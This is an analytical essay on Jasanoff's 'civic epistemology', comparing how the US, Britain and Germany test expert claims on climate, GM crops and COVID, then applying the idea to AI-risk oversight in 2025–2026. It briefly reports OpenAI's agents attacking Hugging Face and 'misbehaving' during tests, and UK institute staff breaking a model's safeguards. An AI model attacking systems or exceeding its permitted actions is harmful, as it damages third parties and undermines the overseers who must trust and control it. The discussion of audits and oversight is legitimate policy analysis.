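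Jasanoff describes a paradox in the American approach to testing expert claims. Americans place science above interests, but they try to reach it by having opposing interests argue, on the theory that the argument will expose each side's bias. A court often decides the dispute. In 2007, for example, the Supreme Court told the Environmental Protection Agency to explain why it had not regulated greenhouse gases as air pollutants. The IPCC had other scientists carefully review its climate reports, but this involved no public argument between opposing sides, and Jasanoff thinks this is part of the reason many Americans remained unconvinced.

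British disputes about climate change took a different form. When a citizen went to court to stop the government from distributing Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* to schools, the judge checked particular statements, found nine errors, and ordered that the guidance notes point them out, but still allowed schools to show the film. In November 2009, hackers released about 1,000 emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, and some people read them as evidence of doctored data. A parliamentary committee explicitly declined to assess the science, but investigated whether the researchers had behaved honestly and cleared them.

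In 1987, Germany's parliament set up an inquiry commission of scientists and politicians on the atmosphere. In 1990 the commission recommended cutting carbon dioxide emissions to 30% below their 1987 level by 2005, and the cabinet reduced the target to 25%. There was almost no public dispute over whether people were causing the warming. The US National Research Council later warned that choosing experts through parliament, rather than through scientific bodies, could damage a commission's credibility. In Germany, however, this arrangement seems to have been a large part of why the findings were credible.

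### The same crops, three kinds of proof

GM crops illustrate these habits well, because all three countries had access to much the same science. *In the democracies of DNA* (Jasanoff, 2005) follows each country's policy up to 2005.

In the United States, university molecular biologists agreed early on with companies that genetic modification was not a special cause for concern. A White House policy of 1986 accordingly told agencies to regulate GM products under existing laws. The agencies asked whether a particular product was dangerous, not whether the method of making it was new. For food, Millstone writes, regulators were satisfied once they considered a GM product "substantially equivalent" to its ordinary counterpart. Anyone who suffered harm could go to court afterwards. By 2000, about five years after the first crops went on sale, the United States had almost 75% of the world's GM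 acreage.

Britain began along similar lines, though its experts were more cautious about large-scale planting. In 1996 the public learned that government advisers had wrongly predicted that mad cow disease would not spread to humans, and had concealed their uncertainty. The public then turned sharply against GM food. The government responded with a more broadly based advisory commission and the *GM Nation?* debate. It then examined each crop's environmental effects more closely than American regulators had, and in 2004 it approved Bayer's maize but rejected two other crops.

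German politicians put much more into law. In June 2004 the Bundestag, the German parliament, limited the amount of land for GM crops, created a national register of them, and made farmers compensate neighbours whose fields they contaminated. A month earlier, the authorities had disclosed that researchers were secretly growing GM crops on 29 plots around the country, after vandals destroyed a research plot.

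A hypothetical seed company with one set of safety data for one kind of maize would face different tests in America, Britain and Germany. In America, it would use the data to show that the maize resembles maize people already eat. In Britain, it would have to persuade a committee that the maize would do little harm in British fields, and people would care who was on the committee. In Germany, good data would not be enough, because the company's customers would also have to register their fields and pay if their pollen drifted. The three countries could treat the maize differently without anyone being ignorant of biology.

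Jasanoff finds fault with all three countries. In the United States, the public had little chance to discuss what the technology was for. The British discussed the facts thoroughly but spent less time on what ought to happen, and *GM Nation?* was never repeated. Germans debated the moral and political questions in public, then set up barriers so high that they may have prevented useful experiments.

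### Sixteen countries and one virus

Three countries are a small sample, and Jasanoff had studied all of them for years. COVID-19 allowed a larger comparison, in which every government faced the same new danger at nearly the same time. *Comparative Covid Response* (Jasanoff, Hilgartner and colleagues, 2021) covered 16 countries, including seven in Europe (Austria, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom) and six in Asia (China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan). The others were Australia, Brazil and the United States. Teams from Indonesia and Peru, along with an Africa group, took part as affiliates. More than 60 researchers worked on the project, with leaders at Harvard, Cornell and Arizona State universities.

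The qualitative study began in April 2020 and compared how countries' policies developed instead of ranking the countries. Jasanoff and Stephen Hilgartner, two of its leaders, defend this choice in Verfassungsblog's *A Stress Test for Politics* (2021). Rankings kept changing. Germany did well at first, but by April 2021 it was vaccinating people more slowly than the United States, although its deaths per million were still much lower. A table of deaths or vaccinations also leaves out damage to the economy and to politics, which may last longer.

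They sorted countries by what happened in health, the economy and politics during the first year. *Control* countries, such as Taiwan, responded coherently and kept a good deal of control in all or most of the three areas. *Consensus* countries, such as Germany, broadly agreed on what to do, but their economies suffered considerably. In *chaos* countries, such as the United States under President Trump, people fought over the goals and the measures in every area.

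The study mainly traces trust in experts to politics. Where people trusted their political institutions, they tended to trust experts too, and both kinds of trust were stronger in control and consensus countries. Jasanoff and Hilgartner therefore treat distrust of experts as a symptom of a damaged relationship between citizens and the state. In a March 2021 Pew Research Center poll, for example, only 41% of Republicans thought the outbreak was a major threat to the health of the American population, compared with 82% of Democrats, but about 82% in each party thought it was a major threat to the economy. People could see closed shops for themselves, but they often had to take somebody's word for the danger to health, and by then it mattered which political side that person seemed to be on.

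This conclusion is plausible, but the classification gives it little independent support. The researchers put a country in the chaos class partly because its people were fighting over policy, so low trust there is unsurprising. Success may also produce trust. Jasanoff and Hilgartner themselves write that people in Singapore and China kept or regained their trust as long as the government seemed to hold infections down and the economy up. Jasanoff and colleagues also list other things that made a difference, including economic inequality, the quality of public health services and experience of earlier epidemics. A government that had fought an epidemic before might do well regardless of what its citizens expected of experts.

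What people argued about is better evidence for civic epistemology. Jasanoff observes that in Britain the biggest controversies were over whether powerful people had obeyed the rules, first the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson and the prime minister's adviser Dominic Cummings, and finally the prime minister, Boris Johnson, over parties in Downing Street. In Germany and France, opponents of restrictions disputed the state's emergency powers and whether its measures were proportionate to the evidence. Americans argued about whether officials were following the science. Jasanoff had published her comparison of the countries fifteen years before the pandemic, and these disputes fit it rather well, particularly the British concern with character.

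But she also chose the examples, and a sceptic could pick others. A fairer test would give a few thousand news reports from each country, with the names of people and places removed, to readers who don't know the theory and ask them to sort the disputes by subject. If they still found many more disputes about personal conduct in the British reports, the theory's fit would be hard to dismiss.

### Explaining or redescribing

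Jasanoff has called the concept a "potential explanatory resource", and the STEPS Centre reports that she was anxious not to label the three countries. Princeton University Press claims more for the book, saying it helps explain differences in policy and whether people see the state's actions as legitimate. In her 2022 essay, Jasanoff also makes a claim about causes, that trust eroded most where officials substituted science for open politics. It therefore seems fair to test the concept as an explanation.

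The risk with civic epistemology is that it can explain any result once the result is known. Jasanoff describes the United States as a country that lets the market try things out, which suggests it would be relaxed about stem cell research on human embryos. But in 2001 President Bush restricted federal funding to cell lines that already existed, and in 2005 he threatened to veto a bill to relax the limit. Britain, which was more cautious about crops, allowed research on embryos up to about 14 days old. Jasanoff denies that the American policy is an exception, arguing that Bush was selling a message about "life" to the voters he needed, so the laws of the market were operating in politics. If "the market" can mean both selling seeds and winning votes, it is hard to think of an American policy that would not fit. A simpler defence of her account is that Bush's limit applied only to federal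 money, so private laboratories could carry on.

Anthony Fauci, the government scientist who became a folk hero during the pandemic, is a similar case. Americans are supposed to prefer impersonal science, yet they put his name on mugs and T-shirts, which looks more like the British column. Jasanoff rejects this reading because, she argues, Fauci stood for the caring physician who speaks for everyone. She may be right, but she adds that abstract appeals to science by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) persuaded people less than Fauci did. If institutions keep trust by meeting their public's expectations, those appeals should have worked in America if they worked anywhere. Perhaps the CDC met only half of the American expectation, by claiming to be impartial without first facing its opponents in an open contest. That explanation would save the theory but make it harder to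 say in advance what would count against it.

The comparison also has a statistical weakness. It covers three countries on six dimensions, and on nearly every dimension each country has a different entry. If Germany behaves differently from the other two, any of its six entries could be the reason. Researchers need countries that match the United States on some dimensions and Britain on others to find out which entry matters.

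Singapore comes close to this in the case Davies studied, the regulation of animal experiments. The state licenses each project, as in Britain. The rules for daily care follow the American approach of setting out the results laboratories must achieve rather than exact measurements, and many of the vets are American. In the United States a vet has a great deal of authority under such rules, but a vet who had moved from there told Davies that in Singapore some things "get dropped out" or "maybe don't get enforced as much". The same rule seems to work differently where people don't expect a vet to overrule a scientist, as one would expect from Jasanoff's theory. This is one vet's impression, though, and Davies also points to Singapore's short history of veterinary care and its lack of an active public campaign for animals.

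Millstone's review contains evidence for a rival explanation of why Europe rejected GM food and the United States did not. Once Europe required labels, shoppers began to say they would not buy GM food, retailers refused to stock it, and manufacturers stopped using GM ingredients. In a survey from 2000, 57% of Americans sampled said a label would make them less likely to buy GM food, so American shoppers might also have rejected it if it had been labelled. This explains Europe's rejection without reference to how Europeans test knowledge. It doesn't explain why only Europe required labels. Jasanoff's account helps there, because regulators who have decided that a GM tomato is equivalent to any other tomato have no obvious reason to require a label.

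On this evidence, civic epistemology is better at explaining how a country argues than what it decides. It might have helped predict which accusation would bring down a British adviser, but it would have been a poor guide to whether Britain or America would be stricter about embryos.

### One country, several ways of arguing

The sociologist Federico Brandmayr objects to attributing one way of knowing to a whole nation. *Public Epistemologies and Intellectual Interventions in Contemporary Italy* (Brandmayr, 2019) examines a debate in the Italian parliament in September 2018. The government wanted to let parents certify their children's vaccinations themselves, without showing a medical document. Opponents called this an attack on science and insisted that there is only one scientific method. The government's supporters accused them of "scientocracy", and a senator on that side said that science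 could become politics by other means. Each side had a professor of economics to speak for it.

Brandmayr concludes that Italians had at least two competing theories of what science is and whom to believe, and that politicians used them to win arguments. He acknowledges that Jasanoff never claimed uniformity, since she wrote that a civic epistemology is not "a seamless way of knowing" that everybody shares. Clark Miller, who also works with the concept, accepts that democracies contain several knowledge systems, but Brandmayr points out that Miller still writes about the United States as if it had a single civic epistemology.

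One possible reply is that people who disagree can still share a way of settling disputes. American opponents of mask mandates went to court, as Americans usually do in Jasanoff's account, and in April 2022 a federal judge in Florida struck down the mandate for airports and public transport. To that extent both sides were using the same civic epistemology. But in Jasanoff's account, American courts and agencies are also supposed to end disputes that scientists can't settle, and this ruling didn't end the dispute over masks. If people accept a court's verdict only when they win, they no longer share much of a civic epistemology. Jasanoff concedes that each side in America now doubts the other's honesty about facts, and says there is no cure-all. She recommends letting more people help frame the questions and paying more attention to minority views. These recommendations are sensible, but they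 don't settle whether the nation is still the right unit of analysis.

Other researchers still compare nations but also examine differences within each one. Davies's study of animal research found that neither Britain nor the United States can be labelled simply as centralised or decentralised. The British state licenses experiments centrally but spreads authority over the animals' daily care among many people. In the United States, a local committee approves experiments, while the vet holds most of the authority over care.

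Skelton, Porter and colleagues (2017), in *The social and scientific values that shape national climate scenarios*, compared official forecasts of the future climate in Britain, Switzerland and the Netherlands. The British scientists published probabilities for squares of land 25 kilometres across. The Swiss gave ranges for three large regions and at first left out most of the Alps, while the Dutch offered four scenarios for the whole country because they didn't think finer predictions would be any good. Skelton and colleagues attribute such differences to different values, and warn that scientists should respect each country's civic epistemology when they work with the people who use forecasts. They drew on 37 documents and 15 interviews with scientists and advisers who helped produce the forecasts. These sources are good evidence of what those people considered sound science, but they can't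 establish what the Swiss or Dutch public expected.

*Cultures of care?* (Friese, Nuyts and Pardo-Guerra, 2019) stretches the concept further, to cover British scientists' everyday assumptions about caring for laboratory animals. These assumptions may be useful to study, but Jasanoff defined civic epistemology by what the public expects of the state, and the term becomes less informative as it covers more kinds of belief.

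### Accepted and wrong

A public can accept a way of testing claims that doesn't work. The British were largely content to leave food safety to trusted advisers until 1996, when news came out that the advisers had been wrong about mad cow disease. Public acceptance is therefore not enough to make a civic epistemology good.

Jasanoff evidently doesn't believe this, since she criticizes how all three countries handled biotechnology. In a passage of the book that Brandmayr quotes, she describes a nation's civic epistemology as its "capacity for generating reliable collective knowledge". Such a capacity can be strong or weak, unlike the public expectations in her website's definition, which can be widespread without being useful. Brandmayr complains that describing civic epistemology as a capacity mixes judging a society with understanding it. The mixture also makes Jasanoff harder to pin down,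 because she can use one definition to answer the charge of relativism and the other to describe national differences.

Jasanoff is also reluctant to say what "reliable" would mean. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that a democracy needs a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on its own procedures. Jasanoff replies that such a standard is much easier to want than to find, because whatever a government treats as a fact results from methods that people have agreed to use. This seems right as a description of how claims become official, but it leaves out cases in which a claim satisfies the procedure and turns out to be false. Didier Raoult, a well-qualified doctor on France's COVID-19 committee, won wide support for treating the disease with hydroxychloroquine, and large trials then found that the drug did not help patients in hospital. The trials also relied on agreed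 conventions about evidence, but the people running them could not decide how many patients would recover.

A government could keep its country's usual way of testing expert claims and still check ten years later which of the claims it had accepted were true. For mad cow disease, it would have to count the people who fell ill, and that number wouldn't depend on how much the public had trusted the advisers.

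## How governments and publics test claims about AI risk

Jasanoff published her comparison of national styles in 2005, so she can't have fitted it to government action on frontier AI in 2025 and 2026. AI is therefore a fair test of the idea, provided the predictions come before the evidence. These predictions are inferences from her work on biotechnology and climate policy, and Jasanoff has not made them herself.

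If the American style of civic epistemology has lasted, we would expect opponents to attack a developer's claims publicly, through lawsuits and hostile hearings, and few people to believe an examiner with a financial stake. A quiet agreement between the government and the companies would be evidence against the theory. In Britain, we would expect a small group of respected people to try out the models and report what they saw, and Parliament and ministers, rather than judges, to hold them to account.

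The six dimensions compare nations, so they give no direct prediction for the European Union. The nearest substitute is Germany's style, in which experts and interested groups would negotiate a shared text, partly in private, and a legislature would make it binding.

| Measure, and its status in early December 2026 | Who may demand evidence | Who tests it | What the public sees | Who can contest it |
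|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US Senate inquiry into OpenAI**, open since September | The subcommittee's chairman | Senators and their staff | The chairman's letter and whatever senators release | OpenAI and other senators, in public |
| **Illinois audit law**, signed in July; audits start in 2028 | The auditor and state officials | An auditor the developer hires | A summary and a redacted audit report | The state's attorney general |
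| **White House accord**, signed in September; auditors due by 31 December | Nobody, by law | The developer's own team and an auditor it hires | The text of the accord; audit reports go to the company's board | The board |
| **UK AI Security Institute**, at work since 2023 | Nobody, by law; developers agree to give access | The institute's staff | The findings it publishes | Parliament, by questioning ministers |
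| **EU AI Act**, with Commission powers over general-purpose models since 2 August | The Commission's AI Office | The AI Office, with advice from scientists | Summaries of training data; the Commission keeps some of its inquiries anonymous | Companies, in the EU's courts; others can complain to the AI Office |

### America argues, then signs an accord

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents led to the kind of dispute the theory predicts. On 9 September 2026, Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that Hawley asked 16 detailed questions and wanted answers and documents by 1 October.

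Hawley drew much of his case against OpenAI from the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, and he used both its findings and its gaps against the company, as a lawyer would. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), he accused OpenAI of knowing that its agents were misbehaving and letting the tests continue. The investigators had not established when OpenAI found out, because that was outside their scope. Hawley also complained that they could not question the model involved in 95% of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it.

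Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another senator, Democrat Chris Van Hollen, instead asked Altman to let federal cybersecurity agencies see enough to assess the models themselves. Government experts would then make the assessment, and they might never publish their findings. OpenAI's spokesman replied to both senators that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

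More public argument is probably coming. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes promises by incoming committee chairs to investigate AI companies. When somebody online suggested televised trials of technology executives, Senator Ed Markey answered that Democrats would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". But a new cross-party group in the House plans to find out what caused an AI incident by asking its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services, and this reliance on well-placed contacts is closer to Jasanoff's description of Britain.

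The governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) explains that from 2028 the largest developers must hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance. California and New York had passed similar laws in 2025, but Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) observes that such laws have mostly relied on what developers write about themselves.

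The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. These rules fit the American wish to remove every interest from expert judgement. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, also wanted objectivity but doubted that an audit would supply it. It objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", as WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports.

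Once an audit is finished, the law fits much less well with the theory that the United States tests claims in the open. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) says that only the attorney general can bring civil enforcement actions, so a resident who thinks an audit is wrong apparently can't sue under the Act. The engrossed text also exempts incident reports, unredacted audits and auditors' working papers from the state's freedom of information law. National Law Review says the state receives full audit reports, whereas the engrossed text gives officials a redacted copy. Officials must review developers' incident reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. A yearly state report, due from 2029, would describe incidents anonymously and in aggregate.

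The bill also passed with little opposition. The Illinois House approved it unanimously and OpenAI endorsed it, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Anthropic supported it too.

The White House accord is the clearest mismatch. On 29 September President Trump and executives from six companies signed a one-page document in which the companies promised four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. The companies will meet regularly to work out standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that Trump called this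 "self-policing". Officials met the companies again on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they agreed on an auditor by the end of the year, and on minimum internal standards and a first review by each board committee by 31 January 2027.

Other federal testing is also voluntary and fairly private. In spring 2026 a federal centre for AI standards began making agreements with developers to evaluate their models for national security risks, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026). Mondaq notes that a later presidential order on voluntary reviews has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as frontier models.

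A defender of the theory could treat the accord as one president's preference and look for the American style in Congress and the states. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, gives this defence some support because it would require review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lau and colleagues report that one of its two authors was still rewriting it at the end of November. But the theory is hard to test in the United States if its defenders can always call the president an exception. The defence also doesn't explain Illinois, where the legislature itself chose audits over lawsuits.

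### Britain tests by invitation

Britain's AI Security Institute seems to fit Jasanoff's account of British civic epistemology, in which the public trusts practical demonstrations by experienced people. The government set it up in 2023 to test frontier models and report the results. Its staff gave this kind of demonstration when they broke through all of GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. The institute can't publish the method without helping criminals, so the public has to rely on the people who did the testing.

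The early leaders of the UK's AI Safety Institute do not fit Jasanoff's account of Britain, where experts earn trust through a record of public service. The institute's first chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor, and Geoffrey Irving, who came in to direct its research, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their technical qualifications and industry experience are closer to Jasanoff's description of American experts. The obvious explanation is that in 2023 hardly anyone had learned to test frontier models while working for the British state.

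Parliament has behaved more as expected. In September 2026 its Joint Committee on Human Rights pressed ministers for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, which is how British accountability ordinarily works. Its proposal is less typical, because a general statute would put written duties in place of an understanding between officials and companies. If such a bill ever passes, the institute or its successor might be able to require companies to provide a model instead of asking for one.

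The present arrangement also has a simpler explanation. Most of the leading developers are American, and a British government that demanded their models could lose early access to them, so it would have reason to rely on goodwill whatever its citizens expected of experts. The more distinctive prediction about Britain is that people would forgive the institute a mistaken test more easily than a member's dishonesty. Nobody can check that until the institute has a scandal over one or the other.

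### Europe negotiates a text and then asks questions

The European Union's AI Act leaves much of the detail on frontier models to a code of practice, which was drafted in a way that resembles the German style. Independent experts wrote the code through consultations and published it on 10 July 2025, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission counted more than 1,000 stakeholders who contributed. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers can show that they meet their legal duties by signing the code or by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among those that signed.

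Politicians sat on the German commission on the atmosphere, but the members of the European Parliament who passed the Act didn't write the code. The code therefore includes many viewpoints but lacks the involvement of political representatives, who, in Jasanoff's account, help make such a text authoritative.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives the date as 29 August.

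According to Mondaq, the Commission sent two sets of requests. One asked developers about safety, security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on sale. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, though Arab48 links the figure of 30 to safety measures instead. A request is not a finding that anyone broke the law, and in October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. It has not named the recipients.

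Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, lists three ways for outsiders to raise concerns: a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers, and a channel for companies that build on another company's model. A complaint can start an inquiry, but it doesn't entitle the person who filed it to see the developer's answer. This matches the German entry for visibility, which describes experts and officials doing much of their work in private.

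The Commission sounds less like a negotiator. After the summer's incidents, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is also building secure environments to run its own tests of the most advanced models (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)). Inspectors need such powers and test facilities, but negotiators usually don't.

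The theory explains public argument, as in Hawley's letter and the drafting of the code, better than it explains institutions, which are becoming more alike across the three systems. Illinois, the accord, the FRONTIER Act and the Commission's questions all rely on outside evaluators, which the 2005 styles gave no reason to expect. The most likely reason is that all three governments are dealing with the same few companies. When Illinois passed its bill, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to satisfy Illinois, California and New York together. A developer has little reason to write a separate safety case for each public if one will satisfy them all.

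### China as a hard case

Jasanoff developed the concept of civic epistemology by studying democracies, where people can say what they expect of the state and punish officials who disappoint them. China's government also demands evidence about AI. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service could sway public opinion. The internet regulator publishes lists of registered services but does not publish the assessments for outsiders to challenge.

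China may still have a civic epistemology even if the state tests claims and the public only hears the result, because people can have expectations about how officials ought to reason even when they can't vote on them. The best evidence on this comes from research by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which Abiri (2026) draws on in the legal essay *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*. They found that Chinese respondents considered a policy more legitimate when it followed legal forms, such as published and consistently applied rules, even without independent courts or guarantees of rights. This was true even of online censorship. Signs of fair treatment, such as a chance to speak, had a larger effect.

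So respondents cared about how the state acted as well as what it did. But it is hard to know whether they meant their answers, because a person who believes the police might read a survey has a good reason to say they approve of the law.

Researchers have a partial remedy called a list experiment. Suppose half the respondents see four harmless statements and report only *how many* they agree with, and the average is 2.1. The other half see the same four plus "I trust the government's tests of AI", and their average is 2.6. Nobody has revealed an opinion about the fifth statement, but the difference suggests that 50% agree with it. If 85% agree when an interviewer asks directly, some of the 35 points between the two figures is probably caution. (The numbers are invented.)

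Even a perfect survey wouldn't fix the mismatch between Jasanoff's definition of civic epistemology and her evidence. The definition concerns what people expect, but most of the evidence concerns what they do when an official lets them down, such as suing, holding an inquiry or forcing a resignation. Much of that evidence can't appear in China. An observer who looked only for open disputes would conclude that the Chinese public had no expectations, even if it had the same ones as a public that could dispute openly. Researchers can still use the concept to describe China's official procedures for testing claims, but they can't yet use it to explain much about the public's part in them.

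### When the company writes the evidence

In all these countries, anyone who wants to test a claim about a frontier model starts with a document from the developer. The engrossed Illinois bill lets a developer use a system card as the report it must publish. Regulators of chemicals and crops also depended on producers' studies, so relying on company evidence is not new.

An outsider can now do little without the developer's cooperation. A government that doubted a seed company's claims could buy the seed and plant it. It can also buy access to a released AI model, but the model that drove most of the attack on Hugging Face was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release. The developer also does everything from setting the capability threshold to writing up the result. With maize, several organisations shared these jobs and could check one another's work.

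Limited access to information about AI systems weakens each national style of testing risk claims differently. American opponents can cross-examine only what the company discloses. British experts can observe only the model the company gives them, and European negotiators can't ask for a commitment on a danger until they know it exists.

Outside evaluators help because someone with no shares in the company reviews the evidence, but they do less to address the company's role in producing it. The Illinois auditor may see unredacted documents, though the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed the law and its own framework. Because the developer sets the thresholds in that framework, a company that set a careless threshold and kept to it might well pass.

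Choosing the auditor is a weakness too, even when neither side owns shares in the other. Suppose five firms are qualified, each has a one in five chance of being lenient, and the developer can tell which ones are. The chance that it finds at least one lenient firm is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

If the state chose the auditor at random, the chance of getting a lenient one would be 0.2. This illustration is crude, since auditors have reputations to protect, but no rule about the size of the fee would close that gap.

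The public also has to decide whether to trust the evaluators. Someone who can't judge OpenAI's evidence can't judge METR's reading of it either, so they have to decide whether to believe METR. The national styles might matter again here. Americans would probably ask who pays METR. The British might ask who its staff are and how they have behaved before. Germans might ask which views the staff represent, and want to see more than those of specialists in AI risk.

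The power to test a model without the developer's permission seems more important than any of this. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself if a company's answers are insufficient. The British institute has more testing experience but needs the developer's invitation. Illinois has no laboratory and, under the engrossed text of its bill, no general right to test a model. If the Commission's test environments work, Europe will have the strongest means of checking a developer's claim, regardless of how it explains the result.

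### One report for many publics

The International AI Safety Report is meant to give every government the same account of the evidence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 30 countries, including China, nominated members of its expert advisory panel, as did the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. The writers review published research, record where experts disagree, and make no policy recommendations.

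Those are the standards of academic science, combined with some diplomacy. A claim is included because researchers have published evidence for it and other specialists find the summary fair. The panel of national nominees slightly resembles the German approach, though governments chose the nominees and their publics had no say.

The International AI Safety Report may be received much as the IPCC's reports were, which left many Americans unconvinced. Careful review among colleagues may persuade a German reader, while an American may suspect that the reviewers are friends who already agree. A British reader may judge the report largely by the character of its chair, Yoshua Bengio, which would be unfair to the roughly one hundred other contributors.

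A report on AI risk should give every country the same findings. Whether a model helped a novice with a dangerous task doesn't depend on the country, and a government that received a more comfortable version would be worse off. Each country could still decide for itself how to present and examine the findings. An American committee could have critics question the report's writers in public, while a German one could take the report through an inquiry that included politicians.

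A more serious limitation is that the report can only be as good as the research it reviews. Much of what is known about frontier models comes from the developers' own tests, so even a careful international summary may reflect a company's choice of what to measure. Readers could mistake agreement among nominees from 30 countries for 30 separate checks, even though several of the findings may come from the same system card.

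### Abiri's three principles

Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, makes civic epistemology part of a proposal for regulating AI. He defines legitimacy sociologically, as the widespread belief among people subject to a power that those who hold it exercise it rightfully. He distinguishes alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues good objectives safely, from legitimacy, which concerns who had the right to set those objectives. He wants regulators to aim at both, and offers three principles for legitimacy. He recommends the general devices described below, but the applications to frontier AI are inferences.

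*Integration* means making the rules in institutions that people already accept as representing them. Anthropic currently writes the definition of CB-2, its threshold for help with new biological weapons. Under this principle, a statute or a code supervised by a regulator would define it instead. The regulator would publish its reasons, answer petitions for changes and revise the text on a known schedule. The EU's code of practice is a partial example, but Abiri's principle depends on the public recognising who wrote the rules, and most Europeans have probably never heard of the people who drafted the code.

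Abiri takes from Jasanoff the principle of *familiarity*, that people should get rules and reasons in a form they already know how to judge. Suppose a regulator accepts that a model falls short of CB-2. It could present the same evidence differently in different countries. In the United States, it could publish the best objections next to its replies. In Britain, it could have named examiners describe what they tried and what happened. Abiri also recommends plain-language rulebooks that keep the same categories from one version to the next, with a log of changes, because people can't learn rules that keep changing.

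*Contestation* means having someone impartial review a decision by a set deadline, with a remedy if it was wrong. In July, commercial models' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's staff from analysing the attack on their own company. An outside reviewer on call could have decided within an hour whether to let verified defenders proceed, given the reason in writing, and reported the case so that the developer could change the rule. Abiri insists that reviewers must have guaranteed access to the records and that the company must not decide which cases they hear. Without those conditions, people who appeal learn that the process is for show.

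The principles can conflict. A familiar institution may be slow, and if an agency takes 18 months to adopt a definition, the models it covers will no longer be in use. Familiar American reasons would also include the right to sue, which Illinois seems to have withheld. Abiri accepts that no single design will win recognition everywhere, so he has little to say about a model that one company releases in a hundred countries at once. He suggests a common set of rules with local additions, but somebody would still have to decide which rules are common.

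### Acceptable but unsafe, safe but unauthorised

Abiri's proposal might make an unsafe system look legitimate. If people accept reasons because their form is familiar, a developer can imitate that form. In the Chinese research he cites, legal form made even censorship look more legitimate, which is a problem for his proposal. He acknowledges the risk of "legitimacy-washing", in which companies publish rules that don't constrain them and hold consultations in which participants have no say.

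Suppose regulators present 100 systems to the public, 90 safe and 10 unsafe. People accept 60% of the safe systems (54) and 20% of the unsafe ones (2). Familiar explanations then raise both acceptance rates by 20 percentage points.

| | Safe systems accepted | Unsafe systems accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar explanations | 54 | 2 |
| Familiar explanations that raise both rates | 72 | 4 |
| Familiar explanations that also expose weak evidence | 72 | 1 |

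In the second row, the public is more content and accepts twice as many unsafe systems. In the third, familiarity helps people notice bad arguments, and the number of unsafe systems they accept falls. Abiri's argument depends on the third row being true, or at least on safety tests being strong enough to keep unsafe systems from reaching the public at all.

Researchers could test which row is right by using old cases. They could choose drugs, pesticides or aircraft whose safety records are now known, remove the names, and present the original safety arguments to people in familiar and unfamiliar forms. If familiar forms made people more willing to accept the products that later failed, regulators would have good reason to be careful with those forms. The research on procedural justice that Abiri relies on mostly measures whether people accept a decision, so it can't distinguish the second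 row from the third.

Abiri would reply that the opposite mistake is just as real. He thinks a perfectly benevolent AI could still face a crisis of legitimacy. Social media companies gave people easy ways to speak and organise, but many users still asked why a few firms should set the rules. Meta responded with an Oversight Board that hears appeals and publishes reasoned decisions. Abiri thinks such a body can justify how a company removes posts, but not why the company should have so much power over speech.

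His comparison is a little generous to the platforms, because people also complained that they did harm, so the case doesn't cleanly separate concerns about safety from concerns about authority. A hospital example separates them better. Suppose a hospital replaces the nurses who answer patients' night calls with a model that makes half as many mistakes, and consults no one first. A patient could accept the error figures and still object because she thinks the decision belonged to the hospital's board, meeting in public, or to the health ministry. Lowering the error rate further would not address her objection.
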